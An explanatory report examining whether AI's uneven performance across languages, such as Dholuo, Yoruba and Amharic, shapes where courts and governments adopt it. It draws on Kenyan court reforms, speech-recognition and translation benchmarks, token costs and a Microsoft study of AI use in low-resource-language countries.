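# Does AI's uneven quality across languages decide where police, courts and governments use it first?

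## What does it mean to say that language quality decides where AI is deployed?

AI systems that handle text and speech usually work best in English, and they work worst in languages with little digital text or recorded speech. Courts, police forces and government offices have started to use such systems to transcribe hearings, translate statements and sort files. States may hand public work to AI first where it works well in the local language, and later elsewhere. One cross-country study has compared language with people's general use of AI, but nobody seems to have published a test of whether language predicts use by the state. The evidence on both sides is indirect, and the answer depends a good deal on what exactly the claim means.

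Court transcription is a good example. The UK Ministry of Justice is piloting a tool that transcribes hearings live. The ministry's Justice AI Unit reports in *Justice Transcribe in Courts* that judges in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber now prepare decisions faster, but it gives no figures. If the ministry offered the same tool to a magistrate in western Kenya, the magistrate might be keeping the record in English or Swahili while the witness spoke Dholuo, which has over 4.2 million speakers according to *AfriVoices-KE* (2026), a speech dataset for Kenyan languages. The tool would probably get much of the testimony wrong. In *PazaBench*, Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues (2026) tested 52 openly available speech recognisers on 39 African languages. The best models typically got about a third of the words wrong, and the twelfth-ranked model got nearly all of them wrong.

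But the Kenyan court may want the tool more, because Kenya's courts have no dedicated stenographers and judges must listen, interpret and write down the proceedings all at once. This description of the courts comes from the judiciary's reform plan in the Open Government Partnership's *Create a Digital Justice Framework* (the Partnership is an international body through which governments commit to reforms). It isn't obvious whether the Kenyan court's greater need matters more than the better tool the other court would get.

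### How the systems learn

Developers train a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, by having it predict the next fragment of text billions of times and adjusting its internal numbers after each error. They train a speech recogniser on recordings matched to transcripts. Machine translation needs the same sentences in two languages. *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2021) classifies a language as low-resource for translation if few of these paired texts exist, even if the language has plenty of text of its own.

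AI models do well on tasks that resemble their training data and badly on tasks far from it, as the Stanford computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo explains in Stanford HAI's *Closing the Digital Divide in AI* (2025). A model trained on almost no Dholuo will therefore do badly in Dholuo. Training data in a related language can help, as it does with Spanish and Portuguese. Developers can also fill the gap with machine-translated text, but then the translator's errors pass into the new system. Koyejo's group found that much earlier work on Vietnamese relied on automatic translation and often failed because the phrasing made sense word by word but was unnatural in Vietnamese.

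A low-resource language is one with little digital text or speech to train AI on. *NaijaNLP* (2025), a survey of research on Nigerian languages, puts over 90% of the world's 7,170 languages in that group. There is no agreed cutoff. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviewed 150 papers on such languages and found that lack of data was the most common criterion, while other papers used the number of native speakers or the lack of software tools. Researchers also classify Swahili differently. Koyejo uses it as an example of a language short of digital resources, while Muchai and colleagues class it as mid-resource. The number of speakers is a poor guide too. Kikuyu has about 8.15 million speakers and counts as low-resource, while Welsh has far fewer speakers and a much better digital record.

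Language quality means how well a system performs a task in a given language compared with the same task in English. For speech recognition, the usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words the system substitutes, drops or wrongly adds, divided by the number of words spoken. The rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors.

### Whose language?

In Kenya the state mostly doesn't speak the language that people speak at home. The constitution makes Swahili the national language and gives official status to Swahili and English, as the Kenya Law Reform Commission's *National, official and other languages* sets out. The Criminal Procedure Code, in the University of Nottingham's *Rights during trial*, fixes English as the language of the High Court and English or Swahili for the courts below it. Those are the courts' working languages, the ones in which an institution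 keeps its records and takes its decisions. When Afrobarometer (2025), a survey network, asked 2,400 Kenyans which language they spoke at home, 63 named English and 811 named Swahili. Nearly two thirds named something else: Kikuyu, Kamba, Kalenjin, Luo and a long list of others. (These are raw counts of respondents, so they indicate population shares only roughly.)

A single Kenyan trial may run in at least three languages, according to the law article *Language as a facilitator of the right to a fair trial*. Interpreters translate between them, and an accused person who can't follow the trial has a constitutional right to one free of charge.

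The phrase "works well in the local language" is therefore ambiguous. A tool that transcribes only the magistrate, the lawyers and the interpreter has to handle English and Swahili but not Dholuo, while a tool that interprets for the witness has to handle Dholuo. If we consider the first tool, Kenya is largely an English-language jurisdiction and we would expect it to adopt early. If we consider the second, we would expect it to adopt late. Anyone who ranks countries by "their" language has to choose one of these readings, and the ranking may depend on the choice.

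AI's quality can also vary within a language, including English. Kenya's Chief Justice, Martha Koome, said in a 2025 speech that AI transcription in the courts was about 30% correct at first because "AI doesn't know us, doesn't know our accent", and that it later reached 80% (quoted in Keverenge, 2025, *CJ Koome*). These are offhand figures, not backed by a test that anyone can inspect. Still, a system that scores well on American or British English could do much worse in a Nairobi courtroom.

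### From data to routine use

The claim that language quality decides where AI is deployed depends on four steps, any of which can fail. Data produces quality, quality makes a system useful to an agency, the agency buys what is useful, and it puts what it buys into routine use.

Speech recognisers usually make fewer errors when they are trained on more data. For *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?* (2025), the developer Sunbird AI trained OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper on increasing amounts of Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. Fifty hours of recordings brought the word error rate below 13%, and 200 hours, which any government could afford, brought it below 10%. But *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025) reports an error rate of 32% for the same language, the same family of models and the same amount of data,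 perhaps because the new recordings were unlike those in Whisper's original training. The error rate for Ewe, a West African language, was still above 30% after 100 hours. Sunbird AI also traced 38.6% of the high-error cases in Kikuyu to bad data, especially faulty reference transcripts. The content and quality of the data therefore matter at least as much as the number of hours, and a state can pay for a large dataset and still get a poor recogniser.

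The language itself may also matter, though people disagree about how much. CEPA, a policy think tank, published an argument that no language is inherently less suited to AI than English, and that limited training data and developers' design choices explain the gap. Muchai and colleagues concluded that script and spelling can matter more than the amount of data. Arabic had the highest character-level error of the languages they tested, despite having more data than most. Some of that surely reflects the choice of models, since 19 of the 52 had trained only on English. When the team excluded those 19 from its analysis, the differences between language families weakened slightly but remained.

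The link from quality to usefulness is looser than it looks, because an agency doesn't compare a tool with the same tool in English. It compares the tool with whatever it does now. In the Crown Court, which tries serious crime in England and Wales, paid contractors produce the transcripts, and the ministry plans to study whether its tool can meet the required accuracy, as Law Society of Ireland's *Britain to test AI for court transcripts* explains. In Kenya the alternative is a judge's own notes. There, according to CIO Africa's *Judiciary Set To Launch AI Adoption Policy Framework*, the system transcribes overnight and staff fill in the gaps that local accents have left the next day. A transcript with one word in five wrong would be useless to the Crown Court and might well be a relief in Kisumu. (Or a danger. A word error rate counts a lost "not" the same as a lost "um".)

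Even a useful tool can be deployed only if somebody can pay for it and is allowed to buy it. Kenya's judiciary asked for 46 billion shillings for 2026/27 and got 29 billion. According to People Daily's *Judiciary pushes for faster accountable justice delivery in registries*, the shortfall is expected to affect automation, among other things. Price can also depend on language. Companies usually charge for language models by the token, a fragment of text, and some languages need more tokens than English for the same content, so a tool can cost more in a language where it works less well. Under a policy text from the Judiciary of Kenya (2026), nobody may procure or deploy an AI system in the courts without a committee's approval, and staff may not put confidential case material into outside tools. The confidentiality rule could exclude even an excellent commercial transcription service, whatever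 the language.

The last step is from purchase to routine use, and mundane problems can prevent it. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported in July that Koome said poor infrastructure, staff shortages and limits on computing held back court performance. Judges can also decline to use what the institution has bought. In a February 2026 survey of Kenyan judges cited by CIO Africa, 72.6% said they feared using AI because of hallucinations, which are false statements presented confidently, such as descriptions of court cases that never happened.

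High-stakes deployment means that police, courts or public bodies routinely use AI where an error can deprive someone of liberty, legal status, money or a fair hearing. The chain should end at routine use, rather than at a pilot or an announcement, because that is where people get hurt.

### Four explanations

If the chain mostly holds, the quality explanation is right, and states deploy AI first where it works well in the local language. There are three serious rival explanations.

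The shortage explanation is that AI goes first to places that lack clerks, interpreters or judges, even if it works poorly there. Kenya's courts had 579,954 cases pending on 30 June 2026, even though they cleared more cases that year than came in, according to a November report in allAfrica. The judiciary's policy reserves the first AI pilots for "high-backlog or document-intensive areas", including transcription. Chief Justice Koome gives the same motive in the Judiciary of Kenya's *CJ Koome outlines key justice reforms, pledges responsive Judiciary*, saying that slow typing of proceedings holds up appeals.

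Under the capacity explanation, money, digital records, law and political will determine where AI is deployed, and language quality has little effect. The Kenyan budget gap would be a typical obstacle.

The reverse explanation is that a government first decides it wants AI and then pays to make it work in its languages, so good language quality is a result of the wish to deploy. India launched Bhashini, a state programme for language data and models, in July 2022. *AI's English Problem* (Kumar and Mukherjee, 2026), written by consultants to the programme, reports that it now has over 350 open-source models, some of them in use in government services. Tanzania's courts have a transcription system tuned to the Swahili dialects of the mainland and Zanzibar. But Africa Legal quotes the country's Chief Justice, Ibrahim Juma, on the number of bilingual stenographers the courts would otherwise need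 for 139 senior judges and over 2,000 magistrates. Tanzania therefore also fits the explanation that staff shortages lead to deployment.

The explanations make different predictions. The last column of the table concerns face recognition, which works on images. It isn't language-dependent, because its output doesn't rely on understanding text or speech.

| Explanation | Which places deploy first | Which tasks come first | Does face recognition spread in the same pattern? |
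|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Those whose language AI handles well | Text and speech tasks with low error rates in that language | No. It can arrive early where speech tools arrive late |
| Shortage | Those with the worst backlogs and fewest staff | Whatever the missing staff would have done, such as transcription or interpreting | Only where police are short of staff too |
| Capacity | Those with money, digital records, permissive law and political backing | Whatever is easiest to fund and connect to existing records | Yes, roughly |
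| Reverse | Those whose governments chose AI early and paid for language work | Services the government most wants to extend, with quality rising after the decision | Often earlier, since it needs no language work |

The column on places is the weakest test. Many states that work in English are also rich and keep digital records, so language quality and state capacity predict the same early adopters. Kenya and Nigeria are more informative because both use English officially but have far less to spend. A wealthy state whose language has few speakers would also help separate the two explanations.

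Face recognition is the better test for separating the effect of language quality from that of capacity, because it doesn't depend on language data such as Dholuo recordings. If a country buys face recognition early and speech tools late, language is a plausible reason. If it buys both early or both late, money and administration seem more likely. But police buy the cameras and courts buy the transcription, from different budgets and under different laws, so a gap between the two could reflect who was buying. Testing the reverse explanation requires checking whether the language tools were already good when the government committed itself or became good afterwards with its money.

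### The trouble with "first"

Deployment dates are hard to establish. In July 2024, *Judiciary to roll out AI-powered tool for transcription of court proceedings* (Naliaka, 2024) reported that Kenya's judiciary was "on course to roll out" AI transcription. In August 2025 Koome said transcription was "majorly done by AI". In 2026 a Supreme Court judge, Isaac Lenaola, was still describing a pilot, and the judiciary's plan with the Open Government Partnership schedules full roll-out across all 47 counties for the year to mid-2027. Kenya deployed in 2024, in 2025 or not yet, depending on which of these counts as deployment, and whether it deployed before England depends on the same choice.

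Intron, which sells a speech tool built for African accents, claims that judges in Nigeria's Ogun State have cut transcription times nearly in half, according to TechArena (2025). That may be true, but a vendor's claim doesn't establish that the courts use the tool routinely.

Police use is even harder to date. When a court transcribes a hearing, the parties can ask to see the transcript, but a police force that searches phone recordings or matches faces may have operational reasons not to disclose it, and some forces will have started years before anyone outside knows. Any list of early adopters will therefore overrepresent courts and open governments. If its compilers search in English, it will also overrepresent places that announce things in English, which would make the quality explanation look stronger than it is.

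## How much worse is AI in some languages than in English?

On written exam questions, the best models of late 2026 do almost as well in Yoruba as in English. Cheaper models do clearly worse, and translation into the smallest languages still loses a lot of meaning. The better speech recognisers get about a quarter of the words wrong in unscripted Yoruba, Hausa or Amharic. The language gap is therefore small for a ministry sorting Yoruba letters with the best model, but large for a court transcribing Yoruba testimony.

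### Exam questions

Developers mostly report multilingual quality as scores on a translated exam. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and Global-MMLU extends it to 42 languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists scores in fourteen languages besides English for four of the company's Claude models, from Fable 5.2, the strongest, to Haiku 5.5, the cheapest. Each score is a percentage of what the same model gets in English. Here are five of the fourteen:

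| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

The table measures each model against its own score in English. On that measure, Haiku scores less than two points lower than Fable in Spanish and more than eleven points lower in Yoruba. The real difference in Yoruba is probably larger, because the table leaves out any amount by which Haiku trails Fable in English.

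Anthropic ran this test on its own models at their highest effort setting, where they reason longest before answering, and many agencies won't pay for that. It also left out questions that safety filters blocked or the model didn't answer, up to 1.7% of the questions for any one score. Fable's shortfall in Yoruba is about the same size, at 1.5%, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The table doesn't include Telugu, Somali or Dholuo.

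Other developers' figures are harder to compare with these. Artificial Analysis' *Multilingual AI Model Benchmark Compare Leading LLMs by Language* uses a shorter version of the same exam. On it, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is no longer the company's best model, scores 95 in English and 93 on average across languages. Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance* reports that OpenAI had professional translators translate MMLU into 13 languages for GPT-5, and that the reasoning version did slightly better in Yoruba and Swahili than the company's earlier o3. But an agency would want a comparison with English rather than with an older model.

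The large gaps that people still quote come from older models. OpenAI tested its models on a translated set of easy school science questions for the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). GPT-4o got 94.8% right in English and 65.8% in Yoruba, while GPT-3.5 Turbo got 27.3% in Yoruba, about what guessing would give. Global-MMLU uses different questions, so the two sets of results can't be read as a trend. Still, the strongest models no longer show a 29-point gap on easy questions.

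### What a ratio does to the number of errors

A model that is 87% as accurate in Yoruba as in English can make more than twice as many errors in Yoruba. Suppose an immigration office uses a model to sort applicants' letters, and it sorts 90% of English letters correctly, missorting 1,000 in every 10,000. If it is 87% as accurate in Yoruba, it would sort 78.3% of Yoruba letters correctly and missort 2,170 in every 10,000. If it is 98.5% as accurate, it would missort 1,135.

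In general, if the accuracy in English is *a* and the ratio is *r*, the error rate in the other language is 1 − *ra*, and errors grow by a factor of (1 − *ra*)/(1 − *a*). This factor increases as the English results improve. At 99% accuracy in English, a ratio of 87% raises the error rate from 1% to nearly 14%. A tool can therefore be so reliable in English that staff stop checking it, and still misfile one Yoruba letter in seven. (All this borrows a ratio from an exam. The ratio for real letters could be better or worse.)

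The exam scores also slightly understate the gap between languages, because MMLU questions have four options and random guessing scores about 25%. Correcting for guessing lowers 90% to 86.7% and 78.3% to 71.1%, so the lower score drops from 87% of the higher one to 82%.

Public agencies often can't use the strongest model, either because they can't afford it or because confidentiality rules like the Kenyan judiciary's may require them to run a smaller model on their own machines. If smaller models from other developers behave like Haiku, those agencies get the larger gap between English and other languages. Two offices working in the same language could then get very different quality because one has more money, which makes it harder to treat quality and capacity as rival explanations.

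### What the exam leaves out

Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) object in *M-GATE* that a model can pass a translated exam by recalling facts, without much command of the language. The exam is also multiple-choice, so it doesn't test whether the model can write an answer, and its questions are in tidy prose, unlike a handwritten complaint that mixes two languages. A high score in Yoruba also doesn't show that the model refuses the same harmful requests in Yoruba as in English.

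Burkert and his co-authors work at RWS, a company that sells language services, so they have some commercial interest in the subject. They tested 53 models in 30 languages, from German to Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan. For the translation test, a model translated an English sentence into the other language and then, in a separate request without the original, translated its own version back into English. Three small AI models compared the two English versions and graded how much of the meaning had survived, so no grader had to read the other language. On a sample of 300 sentences, their average grade correlated at 0.78 with the average from three professional linguists.

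On the harder half of the sentences, with scores converted to a 0 to 1 scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest at 0.82 and Nvidia's openly downloadable Nemotron 3 Super scored lowest at 0.40. Across all the models, German averaged 0.88 and Portuguese 0.89, while Fijian, Quechua and Guarani averaged about 0.3. A language's score correlated strongly (0.86) with the logarithm of its share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training.

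Maltese was the main exception, scoring about 0.74 despite having one of the smallest shares of the archive among the 30 languages. Burkert and colleagues attribute this to its status as an official language of the European Union, which brings professionally translated texts and steady institutional support. This partly supports the idea behind the reverse explanation, that public money can make AI better in a language, although the EU didn't translate its documents in order to deploy AI.

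The gap is narrowing. The average translation score for low-resource languages rose from 0.33 with the earliest models in the set to 0.51 with the latest, while the average for high-resource languages rose from 0.82 to 0.85. The earlier averages are rough because the set contains few models from before 2025. The best recent models scored about 0.74 in low-resource languages, which is still lower than the average model's score for German. Developers have released stronger models since the test in August 2026, so today's figure may be higher.

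In the sentences the team found that strong models still got wrong, numbers, dates and idioms mostly survived the round trip. The most common error was confusing or omitting who had done what, especially when a passage involved two people of the same sex and the reader had to infer which one a pronoun meant. In one of the team's examples, a sentence about a woman dismissing a man's concerns came back saying only that someone had dismissed the concerns. A police statement mainly records who did what to whom, so this error would probably do more harm there than the average score suggests.

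Round-trip translation is an indirect test, though. An error in translating back to English can cancel an error in translating into Fijian, so the English can look fine even when the Fijian sentence is bad. A poor score also doesn't show which of the two translations failed.

*M-GATE* suggests that an agency using a second model to check the first one's work would catch most plain errors but miss many subtle ones. In its other test, models judged whether sentences were grammatical, using sentences that linguists had chosen because they fooled AI models. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and on average the models spotted only 45% of the faulty sentences. The same models scored between 0.68 and 0.94 on ordinary mistakes. A fluent sentence with the wrong meaning is harder to spot than bad grammar.

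Models that cost more to run generally translated better (a rank correlation of 0.71). Switching on a model's reasoning mode, which also adds to the cost, improved its translations in all 27 comparisons, by 0.05 on average.

### Reading a document in another language

Officials will often want a model to read a document in one language and answer questions about it in another, for example to check a date in a Swahili affidavit. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) tested this skill in five models by giving them the same articles in 18 languages and asking the same questions about each version. The questions and answers were always in English, so only the article's language varied. The articles came from the Jehovah's Witnesses, whose human translators work in unusually many languages. The main score measured how many words a model's answer shared with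 a reference answer.

The average score was 0.456 when the article was in English and 0.078 lower across sixteen other languages, a loss of about 17%. This probably overstates the loss of comprehension. The score fell by 0.061 even in Portuguese, which has plenty of data, so most of the drop appeared as soon as the article wasn't in English. A model that reads the article in English can copy its wording, which often matches the reference answer, but one that reads it in Portuguese has to translate and may lose points for choosing different words that are just as good. The gap was also much wider on questions about details that the article stated outright, where copying helps most, than on questions about the article's overall purpose.

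Comparing the other languages with Portuguese removes much of this problem. On average, the models scored only 0.016, or about 4%, lower in those languages than in Portuguese, and they did slightly better in Swahili. But they scored about 15% lower in Ayacucho Quechua, 12% lower in Aymara and 11% lower in Fon, a language of Benin. In a side test with 36 questions and four of the models, having the article in English raised the average score by 0.147, while having it in Fon raised the score by only 0.006.

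Human raters could see some of the difference too. They compared pairs of English answers from the same model, each based on an article in a different language, and preferred the one from the better-resourced language in 62% of the 138 cases where they made a clear choice. An agency that compared only English scores couldn't tell how much worse each model gets in other languages. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score in English but the largest drop in other languages, while GPT-5.6 Terra scored lower in English and dropped least.

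### Speech

The gap remains widest in speech recognition, and it affects English too. *AfriVox* (Awobade, Sanni and colleagues, 2026) tested recognisers on English-language proceedings from the parliaments of Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, the closest of its tests to a courtroom. The best of nine systems, a large version of OpenAI's Whisper, got 19% of the words wrong, compared with 2% on a standard set of English audiobooks. Accent explains only part of the difference, because parliaments are noisy and members talk over each other. The paper cites earlier tests in which similar systems did up to 50% better on noisy recordings of native speakers. Chief Justice Koome's offhand figure of 80% implies about the same error rate for Kenya's courts as *AfriVox* found for the parliaments.

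In tests on African-language speech, most of it read aloud, error rates varied widely between systems. In Yoruba, Whisper had a word error rate of 94% and GPT-4o's audio version 101%, so neither was usable. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had 27%, and Sahara-v2, which Intron built for African speech, had 18%. Whisper officially supports Yoruba, so official support for a language doesn't guarantee that a system is usable in it. Even the lower error rates may be slightly understated, because the researchers removed accent marks from the transcripts before scoring. In Yoruba, those marks distinguish, for example, the words for husband, hoe and vehicle.

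*AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026), a second version of the benchmark, uses unscripted speech, including interviews and podcasts, which is closer to how witnesses talk than reading aloud. The table gives rounded word error rates for three systems, including Omnilingual, an openly available speech recogniser from Meta.

| Language | Omnilingual (largest version tested) | Gemini 3 Flash | Sahara-v2 |
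|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 8% | 8% | 7% |
| Kinyarwanda | 10% | 17% | 7% |
| Amharic | 33% | 25% | 25% |
| Hausa | 50% | 27% | 28% |
| Yoruba | 36% | 30% | 27% |
| Fulani | 56% | 73% | 35% |

All three researchers work at Intron, which makes Sahara-v2. They ran the systems under the same conditions, but one step in preparing the data may have helped their own product. To find faulty recordings, they looked for clips on which their best-performing model, presumably Sahara-v2, did unusually badly, then listened to them and removed the faulty ones. They did not do the same for clips on which Gemini did badly. The researchers acknowledge that the good results in Swahili and Kinyarwanda may also partly reflect training data that resembled the test.

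On speech about government, Sahara-v2 had an average error rate of 19% and Gemini 31%. These figures are rough because an AI model assigned the topic labels, and people who checked them confirmed fewer than half. Sahara-v2's error rate was 20% in sentences containing numbers and 23% in sentences containing names. The benchmark doesn't separate errors in the name or number itself from errors elsewhere in the sentence, the distinction a court would care about most.

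Results were worse in a third test, *WaxalNet* (2026), which covers spontaneous speech in 19 African languages. The best off-the-shelf system that handled all of them got 52.3% of the words wrong. Further training on recordings in those languages reduced the average to 31.5%, but training on the other languages in the set was no substitute for recordings in the language itself. A government can therefore improve a recogniser considerably by paying for local data, but on this evidence it should expect the error rate to fall only from about half the words to nearly a third. The best off-the-shelf system belongs to the same Omnilingual family that averaged 32% errors in *AfriVox-v2*, so the choice of languages and recordings alone can change the measured error rate a great deal.

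Newer AI models create a different problem for official records. In the first *AfriVox* tests, general-purpose models that accept audio often paraphrased or summarised speech instead of transcribing it, and they sometimes supplied plausible answers that weren't in the recording. Whisper and another conventional recogniser sometimes repeated text or filled silences with unrelated words. Awobade and colleagues recommend conventional recognisers for legal and medical records wherever they support the language. That seems right, since a clerk is more likely to replay the recording after seeing a garbled sentence than after reading a smooth paraphrase. The advice is less helpful for languages that only the general-purpose models handle well, and in a live interview there may be no chance to replay anything.

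If these differences in quality decide who uses AI first, courts that hear testimony in Swahili or Kinyarwanda should adopt AI transcription well before courts that hear it in Fulani or Yoruba, because the tools for the first two languages appear to be usable.

### Price

Even where a model works well in a language, it may cost more to use than in English, because companies charge by the token and some languages need more tokens. Developers usually train the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, on mostly English text, so it keeps common English words whole and breaks unfamiliar words into many pieces. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, counted the tokens in translations of the same sentences into 20 African languages. With GPT-5's tokenizer, Hausa needed 1.35 times as many tokens per word as English, Swahili 1.54 times, Yoruba 1.85 times and Amharic, which has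 its own script, 7.36 times.

Somide treats these ratios as ratios of cost, which is only approximately right. A document's cost depends on its total number of tokens, which is tokens per word times the number of words, and languages need different numbers of words to say the same thing. Amharic often uses one word where English uses several. If an Amharic translation had, say, 800 words for every 1,000 in English, it would cost about 5.9 times as much as the English, rather than 7.36 times. Yoruba tends to use more and shorter words, so its extra cost may be higher than the ratio suggests.

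More tokens also mean slower answers and less room for the case file. A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once. By Somide's count, a limit of 128,000 tokens holds about 105,000 words of English, 57,000 of Yoruba or 14,000 of Amharic. A file that fits easily in English might have to be split in Amharic, and the model could then miss a contradiction between statements in different parts.

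The extra cost is unlikely to decide whether a ministry buys AI for Hausa or Swahili, but it could for Amharic. In Somide's example of a service that handles a million queries a month, GPT-5 would cost about $183,000 a year in English and $1.35 million in Amharic. Google's openly available Gemma 4 would cost about $50,000 in Amharic, partly because its price per token is much lower and partly because its tokenizer splits Amharic into about a third as many tokens. (In Hausa and Yoruba, Gemma 4 needs slightly more tokens relative to English than GPT-5 does.) An Ethiopian agency would have a strong reason to choose the cheaper model, but it would need its own test in Amharic to find out how much accuracy it was giving up.

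## Do countries with low-resource languages use AI less?

People in countries with low-resource languages are less than half as likely to use AI as people elsewhere, but most of the difference is associated with poverty and poor internet access. A Microsoft study links about two percentage points of the gap to language, though that estimate is uncertain. The study also measures people's personal use of chatbots, which is very different from a court buying a transcription system.

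In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025), Misra, Zamir and their colleagues at Microsoft expected fewer people to use AI where models do badly in the local language. This applies the quality explanation to individuals instead of public agencies.

### How the study works

To give every country a language label, the researchers first sorted languages into three groups using FineWeb2, a public collection of web text in over 1,000 languages. They put English, Spanish, Russian and Mandarin in the high-resource group, and Arabic, Hindi, Korean and Indonesian in a middle group. They then had GPT-5 identify each country's dominant language from the CIA World Factbook. If that language was in neither of those groups, they labeled the country low-resource.

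The figures for AI use come from a companion paper, *Measuring AI Diffusion* by Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use AI in 147 economies. The team used anonymised records that many Windows computers send to Microsoft to calculate what share of users visited any of 19 AI products, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Russia's GigaChat. They multiplied that share by an estimate of how many people have a computer or tablet. Then they scaled the result up for phones, assuming that AI use divides between phones and computers in the same way as other web traffic. Thirty-six economies had too little data, so the team gave each of them an average for its region. Nigeria and Ghana, for instance, both have a figure of 8.71%.

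AI use rises steeply with national wealth (the rank correlation with GDP per person is 0.83), and most countries with low-resource languages are poor. A plain comparison would therefore mostly measure wealth. To isolate the effect of language, Misra and colleagues controlled for GDP per person, access to electricity and the internet, and the age of the population.

They also gave more weight to comparison countries that resemble the low-resource ones. They estimated the probability *p* that a country with a given level of wealth, access and age structure would be low-resource. In the standard version of this method, each comparison country gets a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*). A country as rich as Norway might have a *p* of 0.02 and a weight of about 0.02, while a poor country with a *p* of 0.75 would have a weight of 3. They then ran a regression on the weighted data to estimate how many people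 in the low-resource countries would use AI if their languages had more data and nothing else changed.

### The size of the gap

In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in countries with low-resource languages, compared with 21.3% in other countries, a raw gap of 11.4 percentage points. After the adjustments, the gap was 2.07 points (95% interval 0.38 to 3.76), about 18% of the raw gap. If that estimate is right, removing the language disadvantage would raise AI use in these countries from about 10% to about 12%, still far below the 21.3% elsewhere.

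Misra and colleagues describe the share of people who use AI in low-resource countries as "approximately 20% lower relative to their baseline". This is easy to misread because they divide the gap of 2.1 points by the 10% of people who use AI in those countries now. The result means that use would be about 20% higher without the language disadvantage. Current use is about 17% lower than the 12.1% that the model predicts in that case.

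The researchers detected no change in the gap from 2024 to 2025. They estimated a change of 0.08 points, with an interval from −1.21 to 2.00. The gap is only about two points, so the study could easily have missed a change half that size.

Later data don't show low-resource countries catching up quickly either. By a simple average of the country figures in Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), AI use grew between the first and second halves of 2025 by about 8% in the low-resource countries that have their own data and by about 7% in the others. This comparison doesn't adjust for wealth.

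The gap in AI use between the richer "Global North" and the poorer "Global South", which Microsoft highlights, has widened in percentage points but barely changed as a ratio. It was 9.8 points in the first half of 2025, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). By the second quarter of 2026 it was 12.6 points, with 28.8% of people in the North and 16.2% in the South using AI, according to *S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption* (Nam, 2026). The North's rate was 1.75 times the South's in the first period and 1.78 times in the second. Use is growing at nearly the same percentage rate in both groups, which adds more points in the North because it started higher.

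### How solid are the two points?

Misra and colleagues estimated the gap in four ways. A positive number means that people in low-resource countries use AI less.

| Method | Gap (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted regression (the main estimate) | 2.07 | 0.38 to 3.76 |
| Weighting alone | 2.32 | 0.75 to 3.89 |
| Weighting combined with a separate model of AI use | 1.69 | −0.09 to 3.48 |
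| Ordinary regression | 1.88 | −0.01 to 3.77 |

Two of the intervals include zero, but only just, and an endpoint of −0.01 does not refute the result. The four estimates agree well, but they all use the same countries, labels and controls, so a mistake in any of those would affect all four.

The number of countries is a bigger worry. The comparison group started out large, but some countries in it count much more than others. The usual measure of how much information remains after weighting is the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², where *w* is each country's weight. Here it is 21.1, so the weighted comparison is about as informative as one with 21 countries of equal weight.

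The study may include few low-resource countries. Of the 147 economies, 38 are labelled low-resource, and 18 of those have a regional average instead of their own figure. The researchers probably left out all 36 economies with regional averages. Without them, simple averages of the published country figures are 9.6% and 21.1%, close to the study's 9.9% and 21.3%. With them, the averages fall to 8.5% and 18.9%. If so, the study compares about 20 low-resource countries with about 91 others. It would then have no data from Nigeria, Ethiopia, Somalia or Tanzania, and would provide very little evidence about Yoruba, Amharic or Somali.

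### The labels

Some of the labels are wrong. Indonesia is labelled low-resource even though Indonesian is on the researchers' own middle list, probably because the name that GPT-5 extracted didn't match the entry. Other labels seem inconsistent. French is an official language in both Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire, but Senegal is labelled high-resource and Côte d'Ivoire low-resource. Angola and Mozambique also have opposite labels, although Portuguese is official in both.

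Nigeria and Kenya both count as high-resource, presumably because of English. Nigeria's label may not matter if the study left the country out. Kenya's label probably matters, because Kenya has its own figure (7.8% in early 2025) and is poor enough to get a large weight as a comparison country. But the Afrobarometer survey found that most Kenyans speak a language other than English or Swahili at home. Moving Kenya to the low-resource group would probably widen the estimated gap. Moving Indonesia out of that group probably would too, because Indonesians use AI more than the group's average.

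So these mistakes may make the estimate too small. Misra and colleagues report that other ways of classifying countries gave similar or larger gaps, but they don't give the figures. They also acknowledge that they lack good data on second languages. This seems to be the most serious problem, because a Zambian who reads English can use a chatbot that works badly in Bemba.

The published figures allow a rough check on this. Of the twenty low-resource countries with their own data, eleven have English or French as an official language, including Zambia, Pakistan, the Philippines and South Africa. In those eleven, an average of 23% of people with internet access used AI in early 2025. In the other nine, including Cambodia, Laos, Armenia and Uzbekistan, the average was 11%. The two groups' rates of AI use hardly overlap, and their average GDP per person is similar.

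The eleven countries are mostly African and the nine are mostly Asian, so something else about the regions could explain the difference. The figures for people online are also less reliable because they depend on a second estimate of how many people have access. Still, a difference this large suggests that language may matter a good deal for people who don't also speak a world language, and that giving a whole country a single label hides this effect.

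### What else could explain the gap?

Education is the most obvious cause that the study leaves out. People who spent little time in school may find a text chatbot hard to use in any language, and low-resource countries may have more of them than other countries of similar wealth. In that case, the model's estimate of the effect of language would include an effect of schooling. But part of the effect of schooling may itself be an effect of language, because many children in these countries learn to read in a language they don't speak at home. Digital skills differ too. In Microsoft's figures, 70.1% of people in the Global North have basic digital skills, compared with 48.2% in the Global South.

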